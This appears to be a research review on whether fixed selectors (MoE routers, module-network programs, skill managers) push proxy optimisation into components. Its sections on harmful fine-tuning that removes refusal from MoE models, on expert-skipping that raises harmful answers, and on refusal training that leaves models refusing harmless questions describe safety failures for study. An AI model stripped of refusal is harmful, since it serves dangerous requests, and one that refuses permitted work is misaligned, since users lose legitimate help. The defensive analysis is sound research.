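Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured whether fine-tuning also changes which experts handle harmful requests. Let p be the original model's routing probabilities in a layer, at the last token of a harmful request, and let q be the fine-tuned model's. Safety routing drift is the KL divergence between them:

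D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The sum runs over the layer's experts. Suppose there are two experts, and the original router gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If fine-tuning changes this to 0.75 and 0.25, the drift is 0.007, while a change to 0.5 and 0.5 gives a drift of 0.19.

Three open models were fine-tuned, either on 5,500 harmless instructions and answers or on 5,000 examples of an ordinary task mixed with 500 harmful ones. A classifier then judged their answers to a standard set of harmful requests, and harmfulness was the percentage it labelled unsafe. Drift and harmfulness both rose during training, even with harmless data, and rose much further when the data included harmful examples.

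The two were strongly correlated, but any two quantities that rise throughout training will be. They may also share a cause. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds that ordinary fine-tuning shifts and distorts the hidden-state directions that produce refusal. This explanation doesn't involve routers, so the change in routing could be a by-product of the changes in hidden states.

### Harmful fine-tuning with frozen routers

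The main experiments also test frozen routers, although Kim and colleagues don't present them that way. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices, and they added these matrices only to the attention layers. In OLMoE, the roughly one million trainable parameters are all in these matrices, so neither the router's weights nor the experts' weights could change.

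Harmful fine-tuning raised OLMoE's harmfulness from 0% to 62% even though its router and experts were frozen. Freezing the router's weights therefore did not protect refusal, and the experts can't have absorbed the harmful training. The training changed attention, which altered the inputs to the router and experts, and the routing drifted. When Kim and colleagues trained every parameter instead, harmfulness reached 58%, so training the router and experts as well made no clear difference.

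A provider might respond by freezing more of the model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests such a freeze in models without routers and reports that it has a usable range when harmful examples are mixed with ordinary task data.

### Penalising the drift

Kim and colleagues' defence, SafeMoE, penalises the drift directly:

1. Before fine-tuning, run the original model on 100 harmful instructions and store its routing probabilities in every layer.
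2. Fine-tune on the customer's data for one epoch, a full pass through the examples.
3. Go through the 100 instructions, adjusting the trainable weights to reduce the average KL divergence from the stored probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining epoch.

Step 3 divides the router's scores by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates the penalty on the experts that the original model favoured most. This step doesn't train the model on any refusals.

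At a temperature of 1, the penalty's derivative with respect to expert j's score is qⱼ − pⱼ. In the example above with the larger drift, this is −0.3 for the first expert and 0.3 for the second, so training raises the first score and lowers the second. With LoRA on attention only, training can change these scores only through the hidden states, and the measured drift fell. This is better evidence than that in *Self-Routing* that a loss can steer a frozen router through its inputs, and in this case the steering improved safety.

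The table shows harmfulness and task performance. The summarisation score measures overlap with reference summaries, and the database score is the percentage of queries that exactly match the reference.

| Model and task | Harmfulness before | After fine-tuning | With penalty | Task score, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0% | 62% | 5% | 49.3, 48.9 |
| OLMoE, database queries | 0% | 64% | 17% | 58.5, 59.0 |
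| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3% | 49% | 0% | 50.4, 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, database queries | 3% | 37% | 1% | 70.2, 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0% | 70% | 1% | 52.0, 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, database queries | 0% | 72% | 4% | 70.1, 69.1 |
| OLMoE, summaries, all parameters trained | 0% | 58% | 2% | 50.4, 51.0 |

The penalty added about 2% to training time. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned five larger models, with up to 141 billion parameters, on harmful examples alone. Harmfulness was 67–84% without the penalty and 2–8% with it.

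### Two readings of the result

Kim and colleagues attribute the protection to "safety-critical" experts, which produce refusals when harmful requests reach them. On this reading, preserving the routing is enough. A more cautious reading is that preserving the routing protects the model only while those experts still produce refusals, and further training could stop them from doing so. The LoRA runs can't distinguish between these readings because they left the experts unchanged.

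The run with all parameters trainable is more informative. Harmfulness was 2% in that run, but it should have stayed near 58% if the experts had learned to comply once the penalty held the routing in place. Little of the harm, then, probably moved into the experts in that run.

However, the penalty also trained the router and the shared layers, using harmful requests, so this was not a test of fixed routing. To reproduce the original probabilities in all 16 layers, the model probably has to keep much of its original representation of those requests, and that could preserve refusal whichever experts run. Kim and colleagues did not fix the routing and then train the experts on harmful data, and the objection is about how much harm would remain in that condition. A simpler first check would be to force the original routing on the unprotected fine-tuned model. A large fall in harmfulness would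 support their explanation.

The overall fine-tuning loss was almost the same with and without the penalty. A separate loss for the 500 harmful examples would show whether the model failed to learn them or learned them without becoming harmful elsewhere.

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that refusal depends on which experts run. It studies a way of speeding up models by running only about two-thirds of the experts that the router selects, without any training, so the remaining experts are unchanged. When the prompt told the model not to refuse, the harmful share of Qwen1.5-MoE's answers rose from 46.6% to 65.0%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points. Harmful answers increased significantly in three of the nine models, and two others became safer. Most of the increase came from skipping experts while the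 model processed the prompt and generated the first few tokens, which suggests that Kim and colleagues chose a good place to measure routing.

But the safety-critical experts are harder to identify than their name suggests. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found that harmless and harmful prompts mostly used the same experts, and only a limited subset was used clearly more for one kind. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. *SEAL* (2026) found safety-relevant neurons at about the same density in these shared experts as in the routed ones. Fixed routing would not protect the neurons in shared experts from further training.

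### Freezing the router during ordinary fine-tuning

Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) did train experts with the router frozen in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, but on LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen instructions and answers. Their benchmark, MoE-Bench, compares nine schedules that freeze the router, the experts or neither in each half of fine-tuning. They recommend training everything first and then freezing the router. For four of the schedules on OLMoE, the table gives average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge tests and the share of responses that a safety classifier flagged on three sets of prompts.

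| Schedule | Accuracy | Malicious | CoNa | Controversial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trainable | 65.16% | 57.0% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Router frozen throughout | 65.15% | 57.0% | 69.7% | 65.0% |
| Router frozen in second half | 65.35% | 57.0% | 68.1% | 60.0% |
| Experts frozen in second half | 64.73% | 60.0% | 74.0% | 67.5% |

Freezing the router in the second half gave the best accuracy, but only 0.19 points above training everything. Its safety advantage is also weak on this classifier, which flagged fewer responses on one set, more on another and the same number on the third. The schedule's advantage was more consistent on the other two scoring tools, but one of these tools has identical scores for two prompt sets in every row, so at least one column is probably a copying error. The row for a router frozen throughout is also identical to the row for a router trained at a lower learning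 rate.

Without scores from before fine-tuning, we cannot tell how much refusal the model had lost, or whether freezing preserved any. Results from the second model, DeepSeek MoE, are even less informative about safety, because the classifier flagged almost none of its responses under any schedule. The late freeze is also a mild intervention, because the learning rate fell steadily towards zero and the first half of training accounted for roughly three-quarters of its sum.

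Qiu and colleagues also replaced each model's routing with random routing and measured the drop in accuracy. If the experts had co-adapted with a frozen router and come to depend on it more heavily, the drop should have been larger when the router was frozen. For DeepSeek MoE, it was 29.9 points after fine-tuning with the router frozen and 30.0 with everything trainable. A short fine-tuning run evidently did little to change a dependence that pretraining had already created.

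### Training experts to refuse

Safety training provides the clearest evidence that freezing a router can push optimisation into the experts. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse disguised harmful requests. With every parameter trainable, OLMoE's rate of harmless responses to three kinds of disguise rose from 10–47% to 99–100%.

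When the trained model was made to read each request using the original model's routing, the rate fell to 54–61%. Much of the improvement had therefore depended on sending requests to different experts. The mismatch between the old routing and the retrained experts might account for some of the fall, since no control tested another unfamiliar routing.

The paper's own method, RASA, alternates between two steps. It first trains a selected 10–15% of the experts with the router frozen, then trains only the router to treat disguised requests like plain ones. RASA lost only 4–6 points in the same test, but it had barely changed the routing, so restoring the original routing had little effect. A more informative test returned the selected experts to their old weights, which cut the rate of harmless responses from 100% to 31%. Restoring an equal number of random experts left the rate at 92%.

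Liang and colleagues also tried RASA without the router phase, which leaves a frozen router and trainable experts. On the kind of disguise used in training, OLMoE still gave harmless responses 88–100% of the time. Training the experts alone thus achieved almost as much as the free system, which had relied partly on rerouting. This looks like relocation, though of an improvement the designers wanted, and the comparison is imperfect because the free system trained far more parameters. The result also favours the cautious reading of SafeMoE, because if training can make complying experts refuse under a frozen router, a loss that rewarded compliance could presumably do the reverse.

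Refusal training also uses a flawed proxy. Its loss falls when the model refuses the training requests, and a model can achieve this by refusing almost anything sensitive, including harmless questions. The next table shows the percentage of these harmless questions that the models refused, with ranges over the three kinds of disguise used in training.

| Training | OLMoE | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
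| None | 17% | 5% |
| All parameters | 72–100% | 50–97% |
| Selected experts, router never trained | 14–24% | 14–19% |
| Random experts, RASA's alternating schedule | 34–93% | 36–60% |

The random experts in the last row learned a great deal of indiscriminate refusal, although the router was frozen whenever they trained. This is proxy optimisation in the components, as the objection predicts. There is no sign that freezing increased it, since training everything at once generally produced even more. Because the random experts also trained with a frozen router, freezing can't be the main reason for the low figures in the third row, and the choice of which experts to train mattered much more.

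## Neural modules assembled by a given program

Neural module networks make it easier to measure whether training has diverted a component from its intended function, because their designers give each component a named operation, such as finding objects or counting them. A program determines which components run and in what order. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model have no function assigned in advance, so it is hard to tell when training has diverted one.

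For the question "How many dogs are there?", the program is count(find[dogs]). The find module takes the image and the word "dogs" and marks parts of the image, and the count module turns those marks into a number. In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), the program for each question joins its modules into a single network, and all copies of a module share weights. Training compares the final answer with the correct one and adjusts all the modules that took part.

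The first of these networks got its programs by applying fixed rules to a grammatical analysis of the question, according to Berlot-Attwell's review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021). In some later ones, such as the network in *Learning to Reason* (2017), a program predictor was trained together with the modules.

A program given in advance is a fixed selector. Training rewards only the final answer, so that is the surrogate. The external objective is for each module to perform the operation it is named after. Designers want this so that people can follow how the network reached an answer, and so that the modules still work when a new question combines them differently.

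### One module doing another's work

Suppose an image shows three dogs, two of them black, and the program is count(filter[black](find[dogs])). The find module should mark all three dogs, and filter should keep the two black ones. But if find marks only the black dogs, filter can pass them on unchanged and the count is still 2. The loss is the same either way, so training on this question does not favour the intended split of work between the modules.

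The find module can receive information about colour even when the program passes it only the word "dogs". The language encoder mixes context into each word's vector, so the vector for "dogs" in "black dogs" can also carry the colour. Training can still change what that vector contains, even though the program fixes which word goes to find.

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, found this behaviour in questions about American football reports. To answer "Who kicked the longest field goal?", the find module should mark every field goal and a later module should pick the longest. The trained find module instead marked only the longest, or only the shortest when the question asked about the shortest. The network could still answer these questions correctly, but marking only one field goal made it considerably worse at questions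 that ask how many there were.

### Scoring each module

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured how well modules perform their own operations, a property they call module-wise faithfulness. They studied one network for images and one for text.

The visual network works on NLVR2, a dataset where each example pairs two images with a sentence and the network must decide whether the sentence is true. It builds on LXMERT, a pretrained model of images and text. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and modules such as find and filter give each box a probability of belonging in their output. Every example came with a program, 26,311 for training and 5,772 for development. Subramanian and colleagues produced the programs automatically from crowd workers' step-by-step breakdowns of the sentences, and each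 program also specified which words its modules should use.

For 536 examples, experts drew the correct boxes for every find, filter and similar step. Precision is the share of a module's chosen boxes that match an expert's box, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In the example with three dogs, a find module that marks only the two black ones has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.8. The highest possible average F1 was 0.89, because the detector's boxes did not always fit the objects.

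| Visual network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module that merges overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Merging count, words encoded in isolation | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Merging count, find and filter pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Merging count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

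The network in the second row has a correct program for nearly every sentence and almost the same accuracy as LXMERT, but what its modules do bears little relation to their names. An F1 of 0.11 is far too low to come only from find doing filter's work, which lowered the score by just 0.2 in the example. The flexible count module is a more likely cause. It receives the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it can learn to recognise and count objects by itself. In one case it gave the correct count of three although find's probabilities were meaningless for most boxes. If count doesn't need accurate probabilities from find, training on the final answer does little to make find produce them.

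The exact faithfulness scores depend on the scoring method, but the flexible version was the least faithful and the last version the most faithful under every method Subramanian and colleagues tried. When they averaged over every use of a module instead of over examples, the flexible version scored 0.39 and the last version 0.55.

Some of the unfaithfulness is a failure to learn rather than proxy optimisation. The find module's faithfulness averaged 0.71 on dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.05 on safety pins, which were rare in its training data. The scores therefore overstate how much proxy optimisation took place, though rarity can't explain why faithfulness more than doubled when only the count module changed.

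### Less expressive modules and supervised outputs

The simplest remedy was to make the count module less capable. One version has no trainable weights and adds up the probabilities it receives from earlier modules, so its count is right only if they sum to the correct number. It raised faithfulness to 0.28 but was 2.8 points less accurate than the flexible version. It counts two overlapping boxes around one dog as two dogs, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. The version that merges overlapping boxes avoids most of these errors with fewer than 300 weights, and recovered 1.2 points of accuracy.

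Encoding words in isolation prevents a module from receiving information about the rest of the sentence. The encoder processes only the words that the program assigns to that module, so the vector for "dogs" can't include "black". In a sentence about llamas eating, the ordinary network's find module marked no llamas, presumably because it was detecting only llamas that were eating. With the other words hidden, it marked them. Accuracy was 2.3 points lower than with the merging count module alone.

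The last remedy changes the reward: Subramanian and colleagues pretrained the find and filter modules on another dataset, GQA, where the correct boxes were known. This improved faithfulness with no loss of accuracy, and combining it with isolated words gave a faithfulness score of 0.47. The complete set of remedies lowered accuracy by 2.5 points compared with the flexible network, and reached only about half of the possible faithfulness score of 0.89.

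In terms of the objection's premises, restricting count gives components fewer unintended ways to raise the surrogate, and pretraining brings the reward closer to the designers' objective. Neither change involves the selector. Berlot-Attwell notes that both have a trade-off, since low-capacity modules are harder to extend to new tasks and supervision needs more annotation.

The text network answers questions about passages in DROP, a dataset of football reports and historical accounts. Its programs came from a parser trained on examples for 4,000 questions. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct programs when scoring faithfulness on 215 hand-labelled questions, so that the parser's mistakes did not count against the modules.

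Each text module spreads a probability of 1 over the words of the passage. Its deviation from the annotated passages, or spans, is

I = −Σᵢ log(probability that the module gives to span i)

A lower deviation is better. If there are three field goals and the `find` module gives each a third of the probability, the deviation is 3.3. If it gives the longest 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the deviation is 9.2. The answer score in the next table is F1, which here measures overlap with the correct answer.

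| Training of the text network | Answer score | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Example programs, outputs unsupervised | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Example programs, some outputs supervised | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Example programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| No example programs | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No example programs or direct-answer module | 60.8 | 6.9 |

The supervision came from rules of thumb, without manual labelling. These rules guessed which numbers and dates a question was about, and they supervised only the modules that pick those out. The deviation of the find module still fell from 13.7 to 7.6, so a correct signal at one step can reduce deviation in the steps before it.

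The third row covers programs that leave out a necessary operation. Without a module for choosing the largest number, the program for the longest touchdown is reduced to find[touchdown], and find can be right only by choosing the longest one itself. The deviation rose from 6.5 to 8.4. The work moved into find because the designers had removed a module, which a trainable selector could not have chosen either.

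Gupta and colleagues found a remedy that needs no annotated outputs. They paired questions about the same passage whose programs share a step, and added a penalty whenever `find` gave different results for the two. The penalty applies, for example, if `find` marks the longest field goal for one question and the shortest for the other. They could also pair a question with an invented one, such as "What were the field goals?", without knowing the answer to the invented question. The penalty improved both the network's answers and the outputs of its intermediate steps.

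### When unfaithful modules do harm

Unfaithful modules may cause wrong answers on new kinds of question, so they can matter even to designers who want only correct answers. In one text experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, training included questions about maximums and "greater than", and testing used minimums and "less than", with correct programs supplied throughout. The answer score was 32.3 without supervision of module outputs and 78.3 with it. Modules that had taken over each other's work apparently failed when the program rearranged them.

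In the visual network, the more faithful versions generalised no better across three tests with longer programs or new combinations of modules, and the least faithful version tended to do best. A flexible count module may have learned to extract useful information from the images other than counts. If so, it helps the network answer correctly, as the designers wanted, without doing the specific job they intended for it.

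Berlot-Attwell reviews a network that produces image masks, which show which pixels belong to an object. Most of its modules behaved as intended, but one ended up as a preprocessing step for the others. The researchers saw this by attaching the network's final, mask-drawing module to each intermediate step and looking at the result. A mask contains far more information than a "true" or "false" answer, which probably left less room for modules to swap roles. The case confirms that a useful module can have the wrong name, but a single module can't show how common this is.

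The same review discusses a related network that failed on new combinations of familiar operations even when given the correct programs. Its modules had evidently co-adapted to the arrangements they were trained in. A redesign that passed much smaller outputs between modules generalised almost perfectly on the same test, except on one family of questions. Berlot-Attwell cautions that the redesign also changed several other things, so the smaller outputs may not explain the improvement.

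### Given programs compared with learned ones

These results are direct evidence that components can depart from their intended roles when the program selecting them is given. Showing that freezing the selector moves proxy optimisation into the components would also require a greater departure than with a learned program.

Subramanian and colleagues' text results come close to such a comparison. With example programs and unsupervised outputs, the deviation was 11.2. Without example programs it was 9.5, and it fell to 6.9 when they also removed a module that could bypass the others and answer directly. On these figures, prescribing more of the program made the modules less faithful, as relocation would predict. But the paper does not state whether the runs without example programs had supervised outputs. If they did, they should be compared with the runs that had both example programs and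 supervised outputs, where the deviation was 6.5, and the result reverses. The parser was trainable in every run, so no run had a frozen selector.

A given program could plausibly make things worse by forcing an unnecessary module to run. Some of the visual programs were needlessly complicated. For a sentence about a brown dog with its tongue out, the program finds the dog's tongue and then uses another module to relate the dog to that tongue, although finding the tongue was enough. A learned program could omit the extra module, but a fixed program trains it on a case where it isn't needed, and it may learn to do something else. Subramanian and colleagues describe the programs as largely correct and don't measure how much these cases matter.

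Networks with given programs tend to do better on new questions, provided the programs are good. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested networks on questions such as whether one letter or digit in an image was to the left of another. In the hardest version, training paired each left-hand object with only one of the 35 possible right-hand objects, and testing used the other pairs. A fixed tree, in which separate modules handle the two objects and a third handles the relation, solved even this version. Networks that had to learn how to connect their modules, or which word to give each one, often failed. A fixed chain of the same modules did not solve the hardest version either, so fixing the arrangement helped only when it matched the task.

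In *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained the programs and modules together, with 20 correct programs as examples. Every version answered all the training questions correctly, but one scored only 60.5% on new types of question. Accuracy rose to 85.8% when they repeatedly replaced the program generator with a new one that had only briefly studied its predecessor's programs. Only regularities that are easy to learn survive these replacements. Leaving the selector, here the program generator, free to change had let the system reach perfect accuracy on the proxy, the training questions, with programs that did not carry over to new ones.

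Neither study scored the modules' outputs. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018), people rated how clear a network's reasoning was and tried to detect its failures from the module outputs. Subramanian and colleagues point out that this is different from checking each output against a correct one. Faithfulness is also hard to score when the programs are learned. Training could lead a network to consistently use the module called "find" for counting and the one called "count" for finding, and both would fail if scored by name.

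### Fixed rules and learned concepts

Research on neuro-symbolic systems offers a closer comparison. In these systems, a neural network recognises concepts in an input, and a logical rule derives the answer from them. The rule is not quite a selector, because it combines outputs without choosing which component runs. But like a given program, it specifies how the learned parts contribute to the answer, and training usually rewards only the answer.

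A reasoning shortcut occurs when a network gets the right answer using the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still stops every time. But if the rule changes so that in an emergency the car may pass a red light when no pedestrian is present, the same network will drive at a pedestrian in an emergency. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes these shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective, so more training on the same data is unlikely to remove them.

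*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) compares given rules with learned ones. In one task, a system is given two handwritten digits and decides whether their sum is odd. A system that labels every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1 always gets the answer right but can't tell a 3 from a 7. The next table compares two systems that use probabilistic logic, with scores from 0 to 1.

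| Task | Answer score, given and learned rule | Concept score, given and learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.99, 0.92 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.43, 0.07 |
| Classifying scenes of simple objects | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.25, 0.22 |

Bortolotti and colleagues matched the learned concepts to the true ones before scoring, which avoids the problem with names. In the second and third tasks, the concepts were poor even when the correct rule was fixed in place, so fixing the rule did not prevent proxy optimisation in the learned part. But the concepts were no better with a learned rule, and were much worse in the second task. This suggests that the proxy optimisation under the fixed rule was left over rather than moved there from the rule. In the first task, which has no shortcuts, the concepts were good under the given rule because the model could not produce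 the correct sums without them.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The difference in the third task is within the variation between runs. In the second task, a learned system of a different design scored 0.49, slightly above the given rule, though Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to the greater capacity of its final layer. They also show that learning the rule can allow far more shortcuts, about 100,000 compared with 64 in a small version of the second task, but a trained system learns only one of them, and the number of possible shortcuts doesn't determine how bad that one is.

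Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that deciding beforehand whether a rule allows shortcuts is coNP-complete, so a fast method for every case is unlikely. An easy check does identify some rules that allow them. If swapping two concepts never changes an answer, as with the pedestrian and the red light, the system can't learn from the answers which is which. Takemura and colleagues repair such rules by adding constraints until only the intended interpretation remains.

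Another experiment by Bortolotti and colleagues suggests that it works best to both supervise a system's components and control how the system uses them. They trained a system on pairs of digits, leaving out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one, then tested it on the pairs they had left out. Teaching it the correct rule alone left its answer score at 0.01, and teaching it the correct concepts alone raised the score to 0.40. With both, it reached 0.97.

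## Skills trained under a fixed high-level rule

A neural module network runs its program once per question, but a robot has to choose actions repeatedly, and each choice changes the situation for the next one. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits this work between a high-level policy, often called the manager, and a set of skills. The manager is the selector and picks a skill based on the current situation. That skill then controls the motors for a while before the manager picks again.

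In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk through a C-shaped maze. Its manager senses the walls and the goal, and chooses among six skills that sense only the robot's own joints. Each chosen skill runs for 100 steps early in training and 10 steps later. There is no settled way to divide a task into skills. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write that it is still unclear what makes a good structure and which problems benefit from one.

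### Freezing the skills instead

Researchers usually freeze the skills rather than the manager that selects them. They first train the skills on a simple reward, such as moving fast, then freeze them and train a new manager for each task. Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of freezing with six skills previously rewarded for moving as far as possible. In the new task, the robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs, and it lost points for speed. A manager with frozen skills learned as quickly at first as one whose skills kept training, but ended with a lower score. The proxy optimisation from the first stage stayed in the skills, and the manager could only choose among them.

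Training both levels together has a different problem. The reward depends on what the manager and skills achieve jointly, so it doesn't require the manager's choices to be meaningful. One skill can learn to do the whole task, so that the manager can pick it every time, or each skill can shrink to a single motor command, so that the manager has to select every command itself. Li, Tang and colleagues warn that Option-Critic, an earlier joint-training method, can degenerate in either way. Li, Florensa and colleagues add that such methods need extra penalties to keep the skills from collapsing, and that these penalties can be hard to tune and affect the final performance.

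The ant's skills can't sense the walls or the goal, partly so that no skill can solve the maze alone and the manager's choice still matters. Encoding words in isolation restricted neural modules in a similar way.

### Training skills under a fixed manager

Li, Tang and colleagues train both levels, but their main proof assumes that the manager stays fixed while the skills train. It relies on the manager's value function V, an estimate of the future reward from each state. If a skill runs for k steps, takes the ant from state s to state s′ and collects a reward of r on the way, it receives at each step

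(r + γV(s′) − V(s)) / k

where γ is a discount factor just below 1. Suppose V is 4 at the start and 6 ten steps later, with no reward in between. With γ close to 1, the skill earns about 0.2 per step for having brought the ant to a better position. The proof shows that skills which earn more of this reward also raise the task reward of the whole system, as long as the discount factors are close to 1 and training reliably improves each level on its own objective.

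The skills clearly adapted. After training in the maze, one had become a right turn and another a walk straight ahead, and the ant used the two to get round the corners. This is specialisation and it was useful, since the designers wanted the ant to reach the goal. (In the practical version, both levels learned from the same data. That was about twice as fast as alternating between them, and performance was no worse.)

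However, the proof concerns the task reward, so it also holds for a skill that raises a flawed reward. In another of the paper's tasks, for example, an ant that had to gather food lost 10 points for falling over, and when trained without any hierarchy it raised its score by learning to stand still. V is also only an estimate, so a skill can earn the extra reward by reaching states whose value V overestimates. If the designer had frozen V along with the manager, no later experience would correct the error.

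A fixed plan constrains the system more than a fixed manager, because the plan doesn't respond to the situation. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) gave an agent a short list of named steps for each task. In a crafting game, the lists for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood". The agent isn't told what the names mean, and it is rewarded only for completing the whole task. Each name has its own small policy, which the agent uses in every task whose list contains that name. Andreas and colleagues call this the "direct dual" of the usual problem, because the plan is known and the skills have to be learned.

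The list fixes the order of the steps but not their timing, since each small policy controls when it stops and hands over. The policy for "get wood" could therefore collect the wood and also walk to the workbench before stopping. In a single task this would earn the same reward. Sharing the policy between tasks discourages it, because the policy's input includes the state of the game but not the task. If planks and sticks need different workbenches, walking to either one delays the reward in the other task, and a delayed reward counts for less. The penalty that Gupta and colleagues put on paired questions works on the same principle. Sharing does not discourage the extra walk when a step occurs in only one task.

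Andreas and colleagues describe the resulting skills as interpretable and easy to recombine, which suggests that skills can keep matching their labels under a fixed plan. A direct test of the objection would freeze a planner, train the skills on a reward with a known flaw, and score each skill against its label, as Subramanian and colleagues did for neural modules. Such evidence is scarce for skills, so for now the claim that they drift from their labels under a frozen planner rests on reasoning about the mechanism.

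A skill can also do exactly what its label says and still be useless. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (2022) gives the example of a robot whose plan includes opening a door. The robot can finish its task only if it has plenty of battery when the door opens, so it has to visit a charging point first, but the plan's symbols don't include the battery level. A skill rewarded for opening the door quickly would skip the charging point, because the label it is trained on is only a proxy for finishing the task. The paper's remedy is to train several skills for the same subgoal that leave the robot in different states, so that at least one is likely to suit the rest of the task.

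If the reward came from finishing the task instead, the door skill might learn to charge first. It would then do more than its label describes, which the designers would welcome. When a fixed plan leaves out a necessary step, as in the text network without a sorting module, the task may be impossible to complete unless a component changes what it does.

### A selection rule with nothing to train

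Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *APC-RL*, use a fixed formula as the selector. They want a robot to learn from demonstrations that may be poor, or may come from the wrong task. From each set of demonstrations they train a model that generates similar actions, then freeze it and train a small policy to steer it. One more policy starts from scratch without any demonstrations. These policies are the actors, and each has its own critic, a network that estimates how much reward the actor will collect from a given state onwards. At every step the selector picks actor l with probability

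p_l = exp(V_l/η) / Σᵢ exp(Vᵢ/η)

where V_l is that actor's own value estimate and η, the temperature, sets how strongly the choice depends on the estimates. The formula has no weights to train, but it has no information of its own about the actors either. Unlike an ordinary router's experts, each component here supplies the score that decides whether it runs.

Suppose two actors would collect 5 and 4. With correct estimates and η = 1, the first actor runs 73% of the time and the expected value is 4.73. If the second actor's critic estimates 6 instead of 4, the probabilities swap and the expected value falls to 4.27. The table repeats the calculation for other temperatures.

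| Temperature η | Expected value, correct estimates | Expected value, second actor overestimated at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 4.73 | 4.27 |
| 10 | 4.52 | 4.48 |

A low temperature gets the most out of good estimates and loses the most from bad ones.

Training could produce such an overestimate without anybody intending it. Each actor learns to choose actions that its critic rates highly, so it will tend to find actions that the critic rates too highly. This raises the actor's own training objective and, through the fixed formula, its chance of being selected. The actor isn't rewarded for being selected, whereas a web page's owner is paid for visits, but the effect on the selector is the same. A selector trained on the actual reward could learn to avoid an overrated actor, but the formula can't, so fixing the rule could in principle give the components' errors more influence.

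An overrated actor runs more often and collects less reward than its critic predicted, so the critic lowers its estimate. But an underrated actor rarely runs, so its critic has little chance to correct the error. Rietz and colleagues address this with what they call reward sharing, in which all the actors learn from every action. Their generating models are invertible, so the method can translate one actor's action into the command that would have made another actor take the same action.

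They tested both design choices in a car-racing game, using demonstrations from a human driver who averaged about 250 points, where a good score is about 900. An ordinary agent without demonstrations needed about 250,000 steps to reach 900, and the full system needed about 30,000. They then replaced the fixed formula with a trained selector, removed reward sharing, or did both. Only the full system consistently reached the best score.

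The trained selector's failure resembles routing collapse. The actor built on the human's driving was better at first, so the selector kept choosing it. The actor that started from scratch then rarely ran and could not improve quickly, although it could have overtaken the other one. The fixed formula has no learned preference and compares the current estimates at every step.

This is evidence against the objection, because fixing the selector weakened a harmful loop and the components did not undo the benefit. But the evidence is limited, because the experiment covers one game with three random seeds, and the fixed formula did not reliably reach the best score without reward sharing. The game's score was also both the reward and the measure of success, so the actors had no flawed reward to exploit, apart from errors in their own critics.

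Rietz and colleagues did not measure those errors. They estimate each actor's value by sampling one of its actions and looking up the critic's value for that action. They call this estimate "unbiased" because on average it equals the critic's value for the actor, but the critic's value can itself be wrong. Measuring overestimation would require comparing each critic's predictions with the rewards its actor later collected.

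The paper's temperature test gives some indirect evidence that large overestimates did not persist. Performance on a maze task differed little across temperatures from 0.01 to 100, except that a misaligned set of demonstrations did more harm at the highest temperature. At very low temperatures the formula almost always picks the actor with the highest estimate, so persistent large overestimates should have hurt performance there, but it did not noticeably suffer.

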